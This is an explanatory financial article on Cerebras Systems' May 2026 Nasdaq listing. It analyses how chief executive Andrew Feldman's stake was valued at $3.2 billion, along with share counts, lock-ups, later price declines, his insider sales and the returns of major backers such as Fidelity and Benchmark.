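# Andrew Feldman's fortune and public remarks at the Cerebras stock market listing of May 2026

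## Cerebras, its chief executive and the listing of May 2026

Cerebras Systems, based in Sunnyvale, California, designs very large computer chips for artificial intelligence. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 14 May 2026, after an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The shares closed 68% above the IPO price. By that evening, the stake of Andrew Feldman, the co-founder and chief executive, was worth $3.2 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cerebras CEO Is Worth $3.2 Billion After Year’s Largest IPO* (2026). Around the same time, Feldman spoke publicly about why Cerebras had listed and warned that American chip manufacturing could need 10 to 15 years to catch up.

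### The company and its chip

To make most processors, a factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer, a thin disc often 12 inches across, and then cuts the wafer into separate chips. Cerebras leaves the wafer in one piece and makes it into a single processor, called a wafer-scale chip. The company's IPO prospectus, the document that describes it to potential investors, gives the current model's area as 46,225 square millimetres. That is 58 times the size of the B200, a chip from Nvidia, which dominates the AI processor market.

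Cerebras builds its chips so large to reduce the need to move data. An AI model consists of a huge set of numbers, which a processor has to fetch from memory repeatedly as it composes an answer. In ordinary AI hardware those numbers sit in separate memory chips, often spread across many processors, and moving them takes time and electricity. A whole wafer has room for 44 gigabytes of very fast memory right next to its 900,000 small computing units. The design can also train models, but its main selling point is inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers while a user waits. Cerebras says it is up to 15 times as fast as leading systems built on graphics processors, the kind of chip Nvidia sells. This figure is a best case for open-source models and comes from a document written to sell shares.

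Engineers had wanted wafer-sized chips for decades, but one of the main obstacles was that every wafer has flaws. A maker of small chips can throw away the few that are spoiled, but a chip that takes up the whole wafer will always contain several flaws. Cerebras built spare parts into its chip so that the chip can shut down a faulty area and route signals around it.

Cerebras is an American chip company, but it relies on TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, to make its chips. A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Packaging of the finished wafer, assembly and testing happen in Sunnyvale. Cerebras sells complete machines or rents out computing time on them. In 2025 this brought in $510 million, 76% more than the year before, at an operating loss of $146 million. In the winter before the listing, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed to a multi-year deal with Cerebras worth more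 than $20 billion.

### Andrew Feldman

Feldman, who was 56 at the listing, grew up on the Stanford University campus and later earned two degrees there, one in economics and political science and one in business. Before Cerebras, he had helped sell three companies and take another public, according to Bloomberg Law. He worked in marketing and business development at two makers of networking equipment, Riverstone Networks and Force10 Networks, and from 2007 he ran SeaMicro, which built compact servers. The chip company AMD bought SeaMicro in 2012, for $334 million according to GamesBeat's *AI chip maker Cerebras Systems hits $95B valuation after IPO*, and Feldman stayed at AMD until 2014.

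Feldman also has a criminal record from his time at Riverstone, and Cerebras disclosed this to investors. In December 2007 he pleaded guilty to one count of circumventing a public company's accounting controls, over sales that Riverstone had booked improperly in 2001 and 2002. The court sentenced him to three years' probation and a $5,000 fine. In 2008 he settled a related civil case with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, without admitting or denying its allegations.

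Press accounts disagree on whether Cerebras was founded in 2015 or 2016. The better answer is 2016, because the founders incorporated the company in Delaware in April of that year and Feldman became chief executive. In a letter in the prospectus, five founders date the idea to 2015. One of them, Sean Lie, had designed hardware at SeaMicro and AMD and is now Cerebras's chief technology officer.

### From price range to first trade

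A company that wants to list its shares hires banks, called underwriters, to find buyers and files a prospectus with the SEC. Cerebras did both in 2024 but later withdrew. Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Barclays and UBS headed the list of underwriters for its second attempt.

The underwriters begin with a nonbinding price range. Fund managers reply with the number of shares they would take and what they would pay, and the company and its banks adjust the terms as orders come in. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026) reports that Cerebras proposed on 4 May to sell 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each, raised this a week later to 30 million shares at $150 to $160, and settled on $185 on the evening of 13 May. The $185 was the offer price, which buyers in the IPO paid.

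David Yakobovitch of DataPower Capital, an investor in Cerebras, said in Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy* that orders came to 20 times the shares on sale. He had an interest in the deal looking popular, and fund managers tend to request more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction of their order. Still, the final price was 48% above the top of the first range, which is hard to explain without very heavy demand.

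Cerebras sold 30 million shares at $185 each, raising $5.55 billion. At the top of the original price range, 28 million shares would have raised $3.5 billion, which is consistent with the report in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026) that the sale raised nearly 60% more than its first target. The underwriters kept about $4.35 per share, or $130 million in all, and Cerebras received the remaining $5.42 billion. All the shares were newly issued by the company, so Feldman sold none of his own in the offering and received none of the proceeds.

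The shares began trading the next day at $350, 89% above the offer price. They reached a high of $386.34, according to Converge Digest's *Cerebras Shares Surge 68% in Nasdaq Debut* (2026). Nasdaq halted trading at one point because the price was swinging so much. The shares closed the day at $311.07.

Investors who bought at the $185 offer price had a paper gain of $126.07 a share at the close, or about $3.8 billion across the 30 million shares. Some of these buyers may have been close to the company. At Cerebras's request, the underwriters had reserved up to 1.5 million shares at the offer price for long-serving employees and people chosen by management, who could include friends, family and business contacts. Cerebras received no cash from the first-day rise. It would have raised $9.3 billion if it had sold the same shares at the closing price.

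Nobody knew on 13 May what the market would pay for Cerebras shares a day later, and the higher price did not last. On 24 June the shares traded below the $185 offer price, according to a bulletin on a Chinese financial site, 东方财富网's *Cerebras跌幅扩大至19% 跌破IPO发行价* (2026). The early rise is therefore weak evidence that Cerebras sold its shares too cheaply.

The sale grew again after the first day, when the underwriters used their full option to buy 4.5 million extra shares at the offer price. The offering closed on 15 May, and Cerebras (2026) reported in *Release Details* a total of 34.5 million shares and about $6.38 billion. Both $5.55 billion and $6.38 billion are therefore correct sizes for the IPO, the first excluding the option shares and the second including them.

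By either figure, Cerebras's IPO was the largest of 2026 at that point. *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is 'not speculative'* (Nolan and Goldman, 2026) identifies only two larger ones among recent high-profile listings, those of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2019 (roughly $8 billion) and the electric carmaker Rivian in 2021 ($12 billion). Cerebras's IPO remained the year's largest for 29 days, until the rocket company SpaceX raised $75 billion, nearly 12 times as much, on 12 June. *SpaceX set a new record for IPOs* (Revell, 2026) reports that SpaceX's IPO was the largest in history.

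### Two values for one company

By the evening of 14 May, Bloomberg Law had reported that Cerebras was worth about $67 billion, and GamesBeat had reported about $95 billion. Both figures use the same closing price but multiply it by different numbers of shares.

Cerebras's outstanding shares, meaning those that somebody currently holds, fall into three classes with equal rights to the company's profits but different voting rights. Class A shares, the kind sold in the IPO and traded on Nasdaq, have one vote each. Class B shares, which the founders, employees and earlier investors held when the company listed, have 20 votes each, and holders can convert them to Class A shares at any time. Class N shares have no vote. The 30 million new Class A shares made up about 14% of the company but carried less than 1% of the votes.

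Fully diluted shares are the outstanding shares plus all those that existing promises could create. Employees hold options, which let them buy shares at a price fixed in advance, and stock awards, which turn into shares after a period of service. OpenAI holds a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, in this case a tiny fraction of a cent each and only if it meets certain conditions. Each new share makes the existing ones a smaller slice of the whole, hence "diluted". Cerebras lists the components one by one:

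| Component | Millions of shares |
|---|---|
| Class A shares from the IPO | 30.0 |
| Class B shares | 185.1 |
| Outstanding shares | 215.1 |
| Employee options | 28.4 |
| Stock awards that depend on further service | 15.7 |
| Awards to Feldman and Lie that depend on market value | 9.0 |
| OpenAI's warrant | 33.4 |
| Class N shares issued after 31 December 2025 | 3.7 |
| Fully diluted shares | 305.3 |

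At $311.07 a share, 215.1 million shares are worth $66.9 billion and 305.3 million are worth $95.0 billion, so both press figures are correct. The table omits a warrant for 2.7 million shares at $100 each, which would raise the diluted count to 308.0 million and the value to $95.8 billion. Leaving it out gives a closer match to the $56.4 billion diluted value that SiliconANGLE reported at the offer price. Converge Digest mentions first-day estimates as high as $106 billion, which probably reflect the opening price of $350 rather than additional shares, since 305 million shares at that price are worth about that much.

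The $67 billion figure slightly understates what the company was worth that evening because its count of existing shares omits the underwriters' extra 4.5 million shares and the recent Class N shares. Adding them gives about 223 million shares and $69 billion. The figure also excludes employee options to buy shares at an average of $4.97, which their holders have strong reason to use when the shares trade at $311. The $95 billion figure counts shares that may never be issued. Feldman and Lie receive the first third of their 9 million shares only if Cerebras's market value averages at least $75 billion over 90 trading days, and the last third only at $250 billion. A middle estimate counts the existing shares plus the employees' options and service awards, but excludes shares that depend on OpenAI's conditions or a higher share price. That gives about 267 million shares and $83 billion.

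All of these sums also apply one day's price to shares that mostly could not be sold that day. Before an IPO, insiders and early investors usually agree to a lock-up, a ban on selling for a set time, so that they do not flood the market. Cerebras's lock-up ran for up to 180 days, to 9 November 2026, and loosened in stages. Employees below executive rank could sell up to 2.5 million shares on the first day and, because the shares closed that day more than a third above the offer price, up to another 2.5 million on the second. Directors and officers, including Feldman, had to wait until the second trading day after the company's first-quarter results, and could then sell only 15% of their eligible shares. More shares became available for sale after the second-quarter results and on six dates between August and October. On 14 May, the shares open to trading were the 34.5 million from the offering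 and at most 2.5 million from employees, together about a sixth of the company.

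## What the $3.2 billion figure measured

The $3.2 billion figure is the value of Feldman's stake, the number of shares multiplied by the share price on a given day. Bloomberg Law published it at 4:27 p.m. New York time on 14 May, 27 minutes after Nasdaq closed. JBizNews' *Cerebras Lights Up Wall Street With 68% Debut, Mints Two Billionaires* gives a share count of about 10.3 million, citing company filings. That many shares come to $3.20 billion at the first-day close of $311.07 and $1.91 billion at the $185 offer price. The latter matches the $1.9 billion in The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*.

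The $3.2 billion was the value of Feldman's Cerebras stake, according to the Bloomberg Law article, although the headline used the figure for what Feldman was "worth". The figure excludes any debts and Feldman's other assets, including whatever remained from the sale of SeaMicro and cash from any earlier sale of Cerebras shares.

### The share count

The count comes from a table of principal stockholders that Cerebras had to publish before the IPO. The table follows the SEC's definition of beneficial ownership, which covers the shares a person can vote or sell, plus any they could obtain within 60 days through options or stock awards. Cerebras counted the 60 days from 31 March 2026, so Feldman's total includes options and awards that vested (became his to keep) by 30 May.

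Cerebras published three versions of this table in ten days. The 4 May version listed Feldman's holding as 10,251,952 shares, which the press rounded to 10.3 million. A week later, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reduced the figure to 10,158,635. The final prospectus of 13 May put his holding after the offering at 10,144,876.

The count fell because later versions of the table subtracted shares withheld for tax. When a stock award turns into shares, Cerebras keeps some to cover the tax. The 4 May table included all 210,429 shares due to Feldman from awards by the end of May. For the second version, Cerebras assumed a tax rate of 44.3% and counted 117,112 of them. For the final version, it used the withholding each executive had chosen, which left Feldman with 103,353, or about half. The final table still shows 10,158,635 shares in the column for holdings before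 the offering, probably a leftover from the second version. Tax withholding accounts for the whole 13,759-share drop between that column and the one for holdings after the offering, and Feldman did not sell those shares in the IPO.

The press count was therefore slightly out of date by the first day of trading. The error comes to 107,076 shares, or $33 million at the close, too little to change the rounded $3.2 billion. The choice of share price matters far more:

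| Share price | What the price was | Value of 10.14 million shares (final count) | Value of 10.25 million shares (4 May count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $82.02 | Board's estimate of fair value, 31 December 2025 | $0.83 billion | $0.84 billion |
| $185.00 | Offer price | $1.88 billion | $1.90 billion |
| $311.07 | First-day close | $3.16 billion | $3.19 billion |
| $350.00 | First trade | $3.55 billion | $3.59 billion |
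| $386.34 | First-day high | $3.92 billion | $3.96 billion |

Each $1 rise in the share price added about $10 million to the value of Feldman's stake. At the close, the stake was worth $1.28 billion more on paper than at the offer price, but about $760 million less than at the day's high. JBizNews wrote that the IPO instantly made Feldman a billionaire. His stake was worth $1 billion at a share price of $98.57, so even $115, the bottom of Cerebras's first price range, would have been enough.

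### What Feldman owned and what Cerebras had promised

Options made up about a quarter of the $3.2 billion. The next table breaks down the final count and adds the awards it excludes. The figures for unvested options and stock awards are derived from the vesting schedules Cerebras published. All values are before tax and before the cost of exercising the options.

| Holding | Shares | Value at $311.07 | In the final count? |
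|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held directly | 7,449,857 | $2,317 million | Yes |
| Shares from stock awards, after tax withholding | 103,353 | $32 million | Yes |
| Shares in two family trusts | 100,000 | $31 million | Yes |
| Options vesting by 30 May | 2,491,666 | $775 million | Yes |
| Options vesting later | 358,334 | $111 million | No |
| Stock awards vesting later | 956,911 | $298 million | No |
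| Performance award | 5,700,000 | $1,773 million | No |

The shares that Feldman already owned, including those in the trusts and those from the awards, were worth $2.4 billion at the close. Adding every option and award, whatever its conditions, brings the total to $5.3 billion. Bloomberg Law's figure falls between these two amounts because it is based on the SEC's 60-day rule.

Feldman's options let him buy shares at fixed prices, called exercise prices, of $2.40 to $7.89 each. Using all the options counted in the stake would have cost him about $8.8 million, or 0.3% of the stake's value. If the gain on these options were taxed as pay, at the 44.3% rate that Cerebras assumed for stock awards, he would owe about $340 million. He would also owe tax on the gain from any ordinary shares he sold. The value of a stake is calculated before these deductions.

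The two family trusts hardly affect the total because each held only 50,000 shares. Feldman and Feldman's spouse are each trustee of one. Both are grantor retained annuity trusts, which pay fixed yearly sums back to the person who set them up and pass any further growth to heirs largely free of gift tax.

Feldman's 2025 pay included a salary of $450,000, a bonus of $487,500 and an award of 400,000 shares, which vest monthly over four years. Cerebras valued the shares at $10.8 million when it granted them. At the first day's closing price, they were worth $124 million.

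In February 2026 the board gave Feldman two more awards that depend only on his remaining chief executive. The first was 500,000 shares over five years, meant to raise his holding to the level of the top 10% of comparable executives at similar companies. The second was an annual grant of 243,902 shares over four years for the previous year's performance. Together with the 2025 award, these give him about 21,700 shares a month, worth $6.8 million before tax at the first-day close.

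### The performance award

The largest award depends on Cerebras's market value as well as on service. It would give Feldman 5.7 million of the 9 million shares that he and Lie can earn. The board granted the shares in February 2026 as performance units, each of which becomes one Class B share when it vests. A third of the units vest when Cerebras's market value reaches $75 billion, another third at $150 billion and the rest at $250 billion. None can vest until six months after the IPO. Feldman has to remain chief executive until the units vest, and he loses any that have not vested nine years after the IPO.

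The $3.2 billion could not have included this award. Each target requires 90 days of trading, and by 14 May Cerebras had traded for only one. The earliest vesting date was in November. Including the award would also add 5.7 million shares to the final count, bringing the total to $4.9 billion at the closing price.

The targets may be harder to reach than they look, because the formula in the prospectus multiplies the share price by the number of Class A shares alone. There were only 34.5 million of those after the IPO, so the first target, $75 billion, required a share price of about $2,170. The required price falls as holders convert Class B shares into Class A. By 30 June there were 103.2 million Class A shares, which lowered it to about $727. If the formula counted shares of all classes, about 223 million, the required price would be about $336, only 8% above the first-day close. Cerebras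 may have intended the formula to work that way.

A later filing seems to combine this award with ordinary shares. *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (Feldman, 2026) lists 13.9 million Class B shares that Feldman held directly in August, after some sales. At the end of June, Feldman had directly held about 7.4 million. The 5.7 million performance units and roughly 0.9 million unvested stock awards account for nearly all of the difference. Multiplying the 13.9 million by a share price will therefore overstate what Feldman owned.

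### The $3.4 billion estimate

On the same day, Forbes' *AI Chipmaker Cerebras’ CEO Is Now Worth $3.4 Billion After Long-Awaited IPO* (2026) gave a figure about $200 million higher than Bloomberg Law's. At least three methods would produce Forbes' figure.

Forbes may have used a price from earlier in the day. The final share count gives $3.4 billion at about $335 a share, a price the stock passed between its opening at $350 and its close at $311.07. Forbes may instead have counted awards that the 60-day rule excludes. Feldman's stake is also worth about $3.4 billion at the closing price if it includes all his unvested options, and his unvested stock awards after tax at 44.3%. Or Forbes may have added other wealth, such as cash and property, to a Cerebras stake of $3.2 billion.

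The word "worth" in the headline fits the last of these best, because net worth normally covers all of a person's assets and debts. But a total rounded to the nearest $100 million is too imprecise to show which one was measured. The two estimates are compatible, and they differ by less than the stake's value changed between the first trade and the close.

### 5.5% or 4.6% of the company

The Information described Feldman's holding as 5.5% of Cerebras. That figure, from the table of 4 May, covers only his share of the Class B stock before the IPO. His share of all classes was 5.4% in the same table and 5.3% in the final prospectus.

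The 30 million new shares reduced this percentage but not Feldman's holding. The press count of 10.3 million shares is 4.8% of the 215.1 million outstanding. Cerebras's own figure for after the offering is 4.6%, which is lower because the company used the smaller final count and a slightly larger total, to which it also added Feldman's options. The 4.5 million extra shares that the underwriters bought lower Cerebras's figure to 4.5%.

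Taking 5.5% of the $67 billion market value gives $3.7 billion, which is half a billion dollars too high, because the percentage is from before the new shares were issued and the market value includes them.

After the IPO, Feldman (2026) reported an even higher percentage in *Schedule 13G*, a form for holders of more than 5% of a class of shares. The holding was 10,397,232 shares, or 9.2%, as of 30 June. That is a percentage of the Class A shares alone, calculated as if Feldman had converted the whole holding to Class A and nobody else had converted any more. The share count is also higher than in the prospectus, mainly because it includes all 2.85 million of Feldman's options. Feldman may exercise even the unvested options, although Cerebras can buy back the resulting shares at the exercise price if Feldman leaves before they vest.

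### Votes

Feldman's wealth depends on how many shares he holds, not how many votes they have. The IPO cut his stake in Cerebras from 5.3% to 4.6%, but his voting power stayed at 5.4% because his Class B shares have 20 votes each.

Even the 5.4% figure assumes that Feldman exercises his vested options, since options carry no votes. The shares he already held, including those in the trusts and from stock awards, carried about 4.1% of the votes.

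Neither figure is enough for Feldman to control the company. The fund manager Fidelity had 10.9% of the votes, twice as many as Feldman. All nine directors and executive officers together had 24.7%, and most of that belonged to two venture capital firms whose partners sit on the board. Before the IPO, Feldman, Lie and the chief operating officer, Dhiraj Mallick, had an agreement with other shareholders on how to vote in the election of directors, but it ended when the IPO went ahead. The 20-vote shares keep public shareholders from outvoting the founders and early investors as a group, but they do not let Feldman outvote the other early holders.

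Feldman's voting power can grow even if he acquires no more shares. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it, and each conversion removes 19 votes from the total. If nearly all of the increase in Class A shares between the IPO and 30 June came from Class B, Feldman's voting power had risen to roughly 8% by then, counting the options.

### Sean Lie's stake

JBizNews valued the holdings of Sean Lie, the chief technology officer, at nearly $1.7 billion on the first day. The final prospectus lists 5,347,647 shares for Lie, a count that includes 983,333 options and 180,600 shares that belong to Lie's spouse. At the close, these holdings were worth $1.66 billion, a little over half as much as Feldman's. Lie had 2.4% of the company and 2.8% of the votes.

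At the $185 offer price, Lie was a billionaire by the 4 May count of 5,433,774 shares, which gives $1.005 billion, but not by the final count, which gives $989 million. The $1.7 billion figure excludes Lie's performance award of 3.3 million units, which has the same targets as Feldman's.

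## What became of the fortune after the first day

Nearly all of Feldman's $3.2 billion was a paper gain, a rise in the value of shares he had not sold. By 30 November 2026, the shares and options behind the $3.2 billion were worth about $1.0 billion. Feldman's sales in August and early September had brought in about $61 million before tax.

### Who could sell, and when

Feldman could not have sold at the first-day price, because the lock-up covered nearly every share that existed before the IPO. According to the Cerebras prospectus, executives, directors and other investors with 71.4% of the shares and rights to shares signed lock-up agreements with the underwriters. An older investor agreement bound holders of another 4.9%, and agreements with Cerebras bound holders of the remaining 23.7%.

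People who signed the underwriters' agreement could not use their shares as security for a loan either. They could give shares to relatives, trusts or charities if the recipients accepted the same restrictions, and could sell some to pay tax on newly vested awards. Company policy also barred directors and employees from hedging, or buying protection against a fall in the share price.

The lock-up ended in stages. The percentages below apply to a person's eligible holdings, which included options and stock awards due to vest by 9 November.

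| Date in 2026 | Part of eligible holdings released | Maximum number of shares |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 7.5%, for employees below executive rank | 2.5 million |
| 15 May | 7.5%, for the same employees | 2.5 million |
| 25 June | 15%, for executives, directors and outside holders | 27.7 million |
| 14 August | 16.7%, for everyone | 36.4 million |
| 19 August, 2 September, 16 September | 6.7% on each date, for everyone | 14.6 million each |
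| 30 September, 14 October, 28 October | 8.9% on each date, for everyone | 19.4 million each |
| 9 November | The remaining 21.5% | About 47 million (estimate) |

The 15 May release depended on the first-day closing price, and the releases on 25 June and 14 August followed earnings reports. Third-quarter results could also have ended the lock-up, but Cerebras published them on 12 November, three days after the lock-up's final date.

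Feldman's first chance to sell freely was therefore 25 June, when he could sell up to 15% of his holding, or about 1.5 million shares. A filing that appears to be Mallick's lists sales that day at prices from about $162 to $186. At those prices, Feldman could have raised $247 million to $282 million by selling the full 15%, less than a tenth of the $3.2 billion. A separate SEC rule that limits how many shares company insiders can sell in any three months may have lowered that maximum.

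### The share price since May

The next table shows the value of Feldman's original 10.14 million shares, including vested options, at later prices. It does not subtract later sales, tax or the cost of exercising the options.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Event | Value of the original holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | $311.07 | First-day close | $3.16 billion |
| 23 June, after hours | About $202 | First earnings report | $2.05 billion |
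| 2 October | $166.43 | Report about OpenAI using Nvidia chips | $1.69 billion |
| 6 November | About $90 | Close near the low | $0.92 billion |
| 11 November | About $102 | Close on the day before third-quarter results | $1.03 billion |
| 27 November | $94.24 | Close two weeks after the results | $0.96 billion |
| 30 November | $99.56 | Last close before the Nvidia partnership | $1.01 billion |
| 1 December, 10:40 a.m. | $126.11 | Nvidia partnership announced | $1.28 billion |

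Most of the early fall in Cerebras's share price came before its first earnings report, though the report lowered the price further. Cerebras beat revenue forecasts but expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, to shrink from 46.5% to between 36% and 38%. Wheatley (2026), in *Shares of AI chipmaker Cerebras sink following first earnings report*, reports that the shares fell 10% after hours, to about $202. That implies a price of about $224 beforehand, so roughly four-fifths of the drop from $311 had already happened. Executives and outside investors were still barred from selling their shares during that part of the fall, so they cannot have caused it by selling.

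Two days after the report, the 25 June release raised the number of shares that holders could sell by about 70%, from 39.5 million to 67.2 million. The shares were already below the $185 offer price. The new supply and disappointment over the margin could both have pushed the price down, and they came too close together to separate their effects easily.

The share price partly recovered over the summer. Cerebras then reported a second-quarter loss of $2.98 a share, when analysts had expected $0.21, and by late August the shares had dipped below the offer price again.

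The steepest later fall came in the five weeks after 2 October, when the shares lost nearly half their value. EconoTimes' *Cerebras Stock Adds 12.7% but Remains About 45% Below IPO Price* (2026) reports that they reached their lowest point since the IPO before recovering to about $102 on 11 November. Nvidia's shares also fell well below their October peak, so a wider retreat from AI chip stocks may have been part of the cause. Two more lock-up releases, in mid and late October, made another 38.8 million Cerebras shares available for sale.

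Cerebras shares had fallen earlier, but they rose 12.7% between the closes of 6 and 11 November, a period that included the largest single release of shares, on 9 November. Nvidia's shares fell 6.9% over the same period. Investors had known the release date since May and may have sold in advance.

On 12 November, Cerebras reported better revenue than analysts expected and named Microsoft as a customer. The shares rose almost 18% in late trading, according to *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026). By 27 November, they were below their 11 November level. *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that they closed at $99.56 on 30 November, 68% below the first-day close and 46% below the offer price.

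The next day, Cerebras and Nvidia announced a partnership to run AI models on a combination of their machines. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) lists several figures for that day's rise, from more than 19% to nearly 27%. The highest is based on the 10:40 a.m. price in New York, $126.11. That was still 32% below the offer price, and the German article *Cerebras-Aktie* (2026) reported on 2 December that the shares were still below the offer price.

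### What Feldman sold

Feldman's largest reported sale was on 21 August, under a trading plan adopted on 20 May, six days after the listing. Executives often know things about their company that the public does not, and trading on such information is illegal if it is important. SEC Rule 10b5-1 lets them set up a trading plan while they have no such information. The plan sets the number of shares, the price and the dates, or a formula for them, and a broker carries it out. Executives and directors must wait at least 90 days before the first trade, so sales under this plan could not begin until 18 August.

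A sale under such a plan reveals little about what an executive thinks of the share price that day. Feldman decided in May to sell some shares, before the first earnings report and most of the fall in the price.

For the August sale, Feldman exercised options on 237,559 shares at $2.72 to $7.89 each, for about $1.5 million in total. He sold the shares for between $195.75 and $210.21 each. InsiderTrades' *Cerebras Systems (NASDAQ:CBRS) CEO Sells $47,338,381.93 in Stock* gives an average price of $199.27. Because the shares came from options, the sale did not reduce the voting shares he already held.

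On 4 September, Feldman sold another 37,441 shares at an average of $210.46, for $7.9 million, according to InsiderTrades' *Insider Selling*. Both sales add up to exactly 275,000 shares, which suggests they were parts of one order. The plan may have set a minimum price, since the shares traded well below $195 for part of the time between the two sales.

Earlier in August, Feldman had sold 26,644 shares at about $222.22 each, for $5.9 million. InsiderTrades reports that the sale covered tax on vested stock awards, so he kept none of the proceeds.

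| Sale | Shares | Average price | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, to cover tax | 26,644 | $222.22 | $5.9 million |
| 21 August | 237,559 | $199.27 | $47.3 million |
| 4 September | 37,441 | $210.46 | $7.9 million |
| Total | 301,644 | $202.69 | $61.1 million |

The total is about 3% of the 10.14 million shares. Feldman realised a gain of about $53 million from the sales of 21 August and 4 September, after the cost of exercising the options. If that gain were taxed as pay at 44.3%, the rate Cerebras assumed for stock awards, he would keep about $30 million.

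Feldman may also have sold shares in June. The prospectus implies that he would directly hold about 7.55 million Class B shares after the IPO, but he reported only 7.40 million on 30 June. A sale, a gift or a transfer could explain the difference of about 150,000 shares. If he sold them at the prices of 25 June, he received another $24 million to $28 million.

InsiderTrades describes the 21 August sale as a 93% reduction in Feldman's position and the September sale as a 69% reduction. Both percentages count only the Class A shares he held directly, a small number created shortly before each sale, and leave out more than 7 million Class B shares.

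On 21 August, Feldman also gave 50,000 shares to a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants to other charities. The shares were worth about $10 million at that day's average price. Subtracting this gift and the August and September sales from the holding reported for 30 June leaves about 10.05 million shares, including options. Assuming Feldman made no other sales or gifts, his remaining holding was worth almost exactly $1 billion at $99.56 a share.

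Other executives sold or gave away shares too. A filing that appears to be Mallick's lists sales on 25 June beyond those needed to cover tax. In August, a holder who appears to be Lie converted 696,798 shares to Class A and gave 213,074 to a donor-advised fund, according to a filing published by Cerebras (2026). The same holder had adopted a trading plan on 20 May.

### Whether it was a windfall

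The first-day jump added $1.28 billion to the value of Feldman's stake, and he could not have known that investors would pay so much more than the offer price. But the lock-up prevented him from selling, and the entire increase had disappeared by 24 June, when the shares traded below $185.

The word applies to people who could sell at the first-day price, such as investors who had bought in the IPO. Employees below executive rank could sell shares worth up to $778 million at that day's close.

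It fits Feldman's longer-term gain less well. He got most of his shares by founding and running Cerebras for ten years, and even after the fall they were worth far more than they had cost. At $99.56, they were 21% above the board's estimate of their value at the end of 2025.

### The employee millionaires

Feldman said in an interview that Cerebras had "made more than a thousand millionaires" (Burleigh, 2026, *CEO of $21 billion Cerebras says it’s minted 1,000 employees into millionaires*). He did not say which share price this assumed.

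The claim is possible even at the November price. The lock-up figures imply that employees below executive rank had about 33 million eligible shares, options and awards, since 2.5 million was 7.5% of the total. A thousand people with $1 million each would together need about 3.2 million shares at the first-day close, or about 10 million at $99.56. Ten million is 30% of the employees' total, so whether the claim is true depends on how evenly Cerebras had distributed the shares.

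An individual employee stops being a millionaire, counting only Cerebras shares, when the price falls below $1 million divided by the number of shares held:

| Shares held | Value at $311.07 | Value at $99.56 | Price needed for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,215 | $1.00 million | $0.32 million | $311.04 |
| 5,000 | $1.56 million | $0.50 million | $200.00 |
| 10,045 | $3.12 million | $1.00 million | $99.55 |
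| 20,000 | $6.22 million | $1.99 million | $50.00 |

An engineer with 5,000 shares, for example, was a millionaire on 14 May but had about $498,000 on 30 November and about $631,000 on 1 December, when the price was $126.11. To be a millionaire, the engineer needed a share price of $200, which the stock crossed several times between June and September.

Tax raises the threshold for being a millionaire. If the 5,000 shares came from a stock award and Cerebras withheld 44.3% of them for tax, the engineer would receive 2,785 shares, worth about $866,000 at the first-day close. By this measure, the engineer would never have been a millionaire.

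Feldman told the *Sourcery* podcast that large gains and losses in personal wealth are stressful, especially when they happen every day. He recalled that at an earlier company, one day's move in the share price had changed his wealth by more than his father earned in a lifetime. He advised employees to ignore daily movements, which they cannot control, and to sell some of their shares. He saw "no reason" for anyone to keep 99% of their wealth in one stock and said that selling a little was not a judgement on the company.

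The engineer in the example could have followed that advice immediately. The first two lock-up releases allowed the sale of 15% of the holding, or 750 shares. Selling them all at $311.07 would have brought in about $233,000 before tax. With the remaining 4,250 shares worth $99.56 each on 30 November, the engineer would have had about $656,000, compared with $498,000 without selling.

Burleigh reports that Cerebras employees can also buy company stock through payroll deductions at a discount of up to 15%. Employees who sell soon after buying can keep much of the discount without staying invested in the company, but if they hold the shares, more of their savings depend on the company that pays their salary.

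Feldman's reported sales were small compared with what this advice recommends. They left him roughly $30 million after tax, while he still held about $1 billion in Cerebras shares and options, so about 97% of the combined sum remained in one stock. Counting his other assets, which could include money from the sale of SeaMicro, would lower that percentage.

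## What Benchmark, Fidelity and the other backers gained

Five investment firms each owned more of Cerebras than Feldman did. After the IPO, the fund manager Fidelity held 9.4% of the company, and the venture capital firms Benchmark, Foundation Capital and Eclipse held 8.1%, 7.0% and 6.2%. Alpha Wave Global, which buys shares in both private and listed companies, held 5.6%. Together their shares were worth $14.6 billion at the $185 offer price. They had invested very different sums, some ten years before the IPO and some only three months before, so which firm did best depends on the measure.

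### Stake, multiple and annual rate

The return multiple is the value of an investment divided by the money put in. An investor who paid $10 million for shares now worth $50 million has a multiple of 5. The annual rate of return, which also accounts for time, is the steady yearly growth that would turn the original sum into the present value. For a single purchase with a multiple of M after t years, the rate is M^(1/t) − 1. Doubling money in one year is therefore a rate of 100%, compared with 7.2% if it takes ten years.

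The next table values the holdings listed in the Cerebras prospectus at three share prices. The latest is the closing price on 1 December 2026, the day of the Nvidia partnership. The stock had risen more earlier in the day, but Yicai's *Cerebras与英伟达达成AI推理合作，股价大涨17.29%* (2026) gives a closing gain of 17.29%, which implies a price of about $116.77.

| Investor | Shares (millions) | Money put in | Value at $185 (offer price) | Multiple at $185 | Value at $311.07 (first-day close) | Value at $116.77 (1 December) |
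|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 20.4 | $800 million | $3.78 billion | 4.7 | $6.36 billion | $2.39 billion |
| Benchmark | 17.6 | $268 million | $3.26 billion | 12.2 | $5.48 billion | $2.06 billion |
| Foundation Capital | 15.3 | $37 million | $2.83 billion | 77 | $4.76 billion | $1.79 billion |
| Eclipse | 13.5 | $145 million | $2.49 billion | 17 | $4.19 billion | $1.57 billion |
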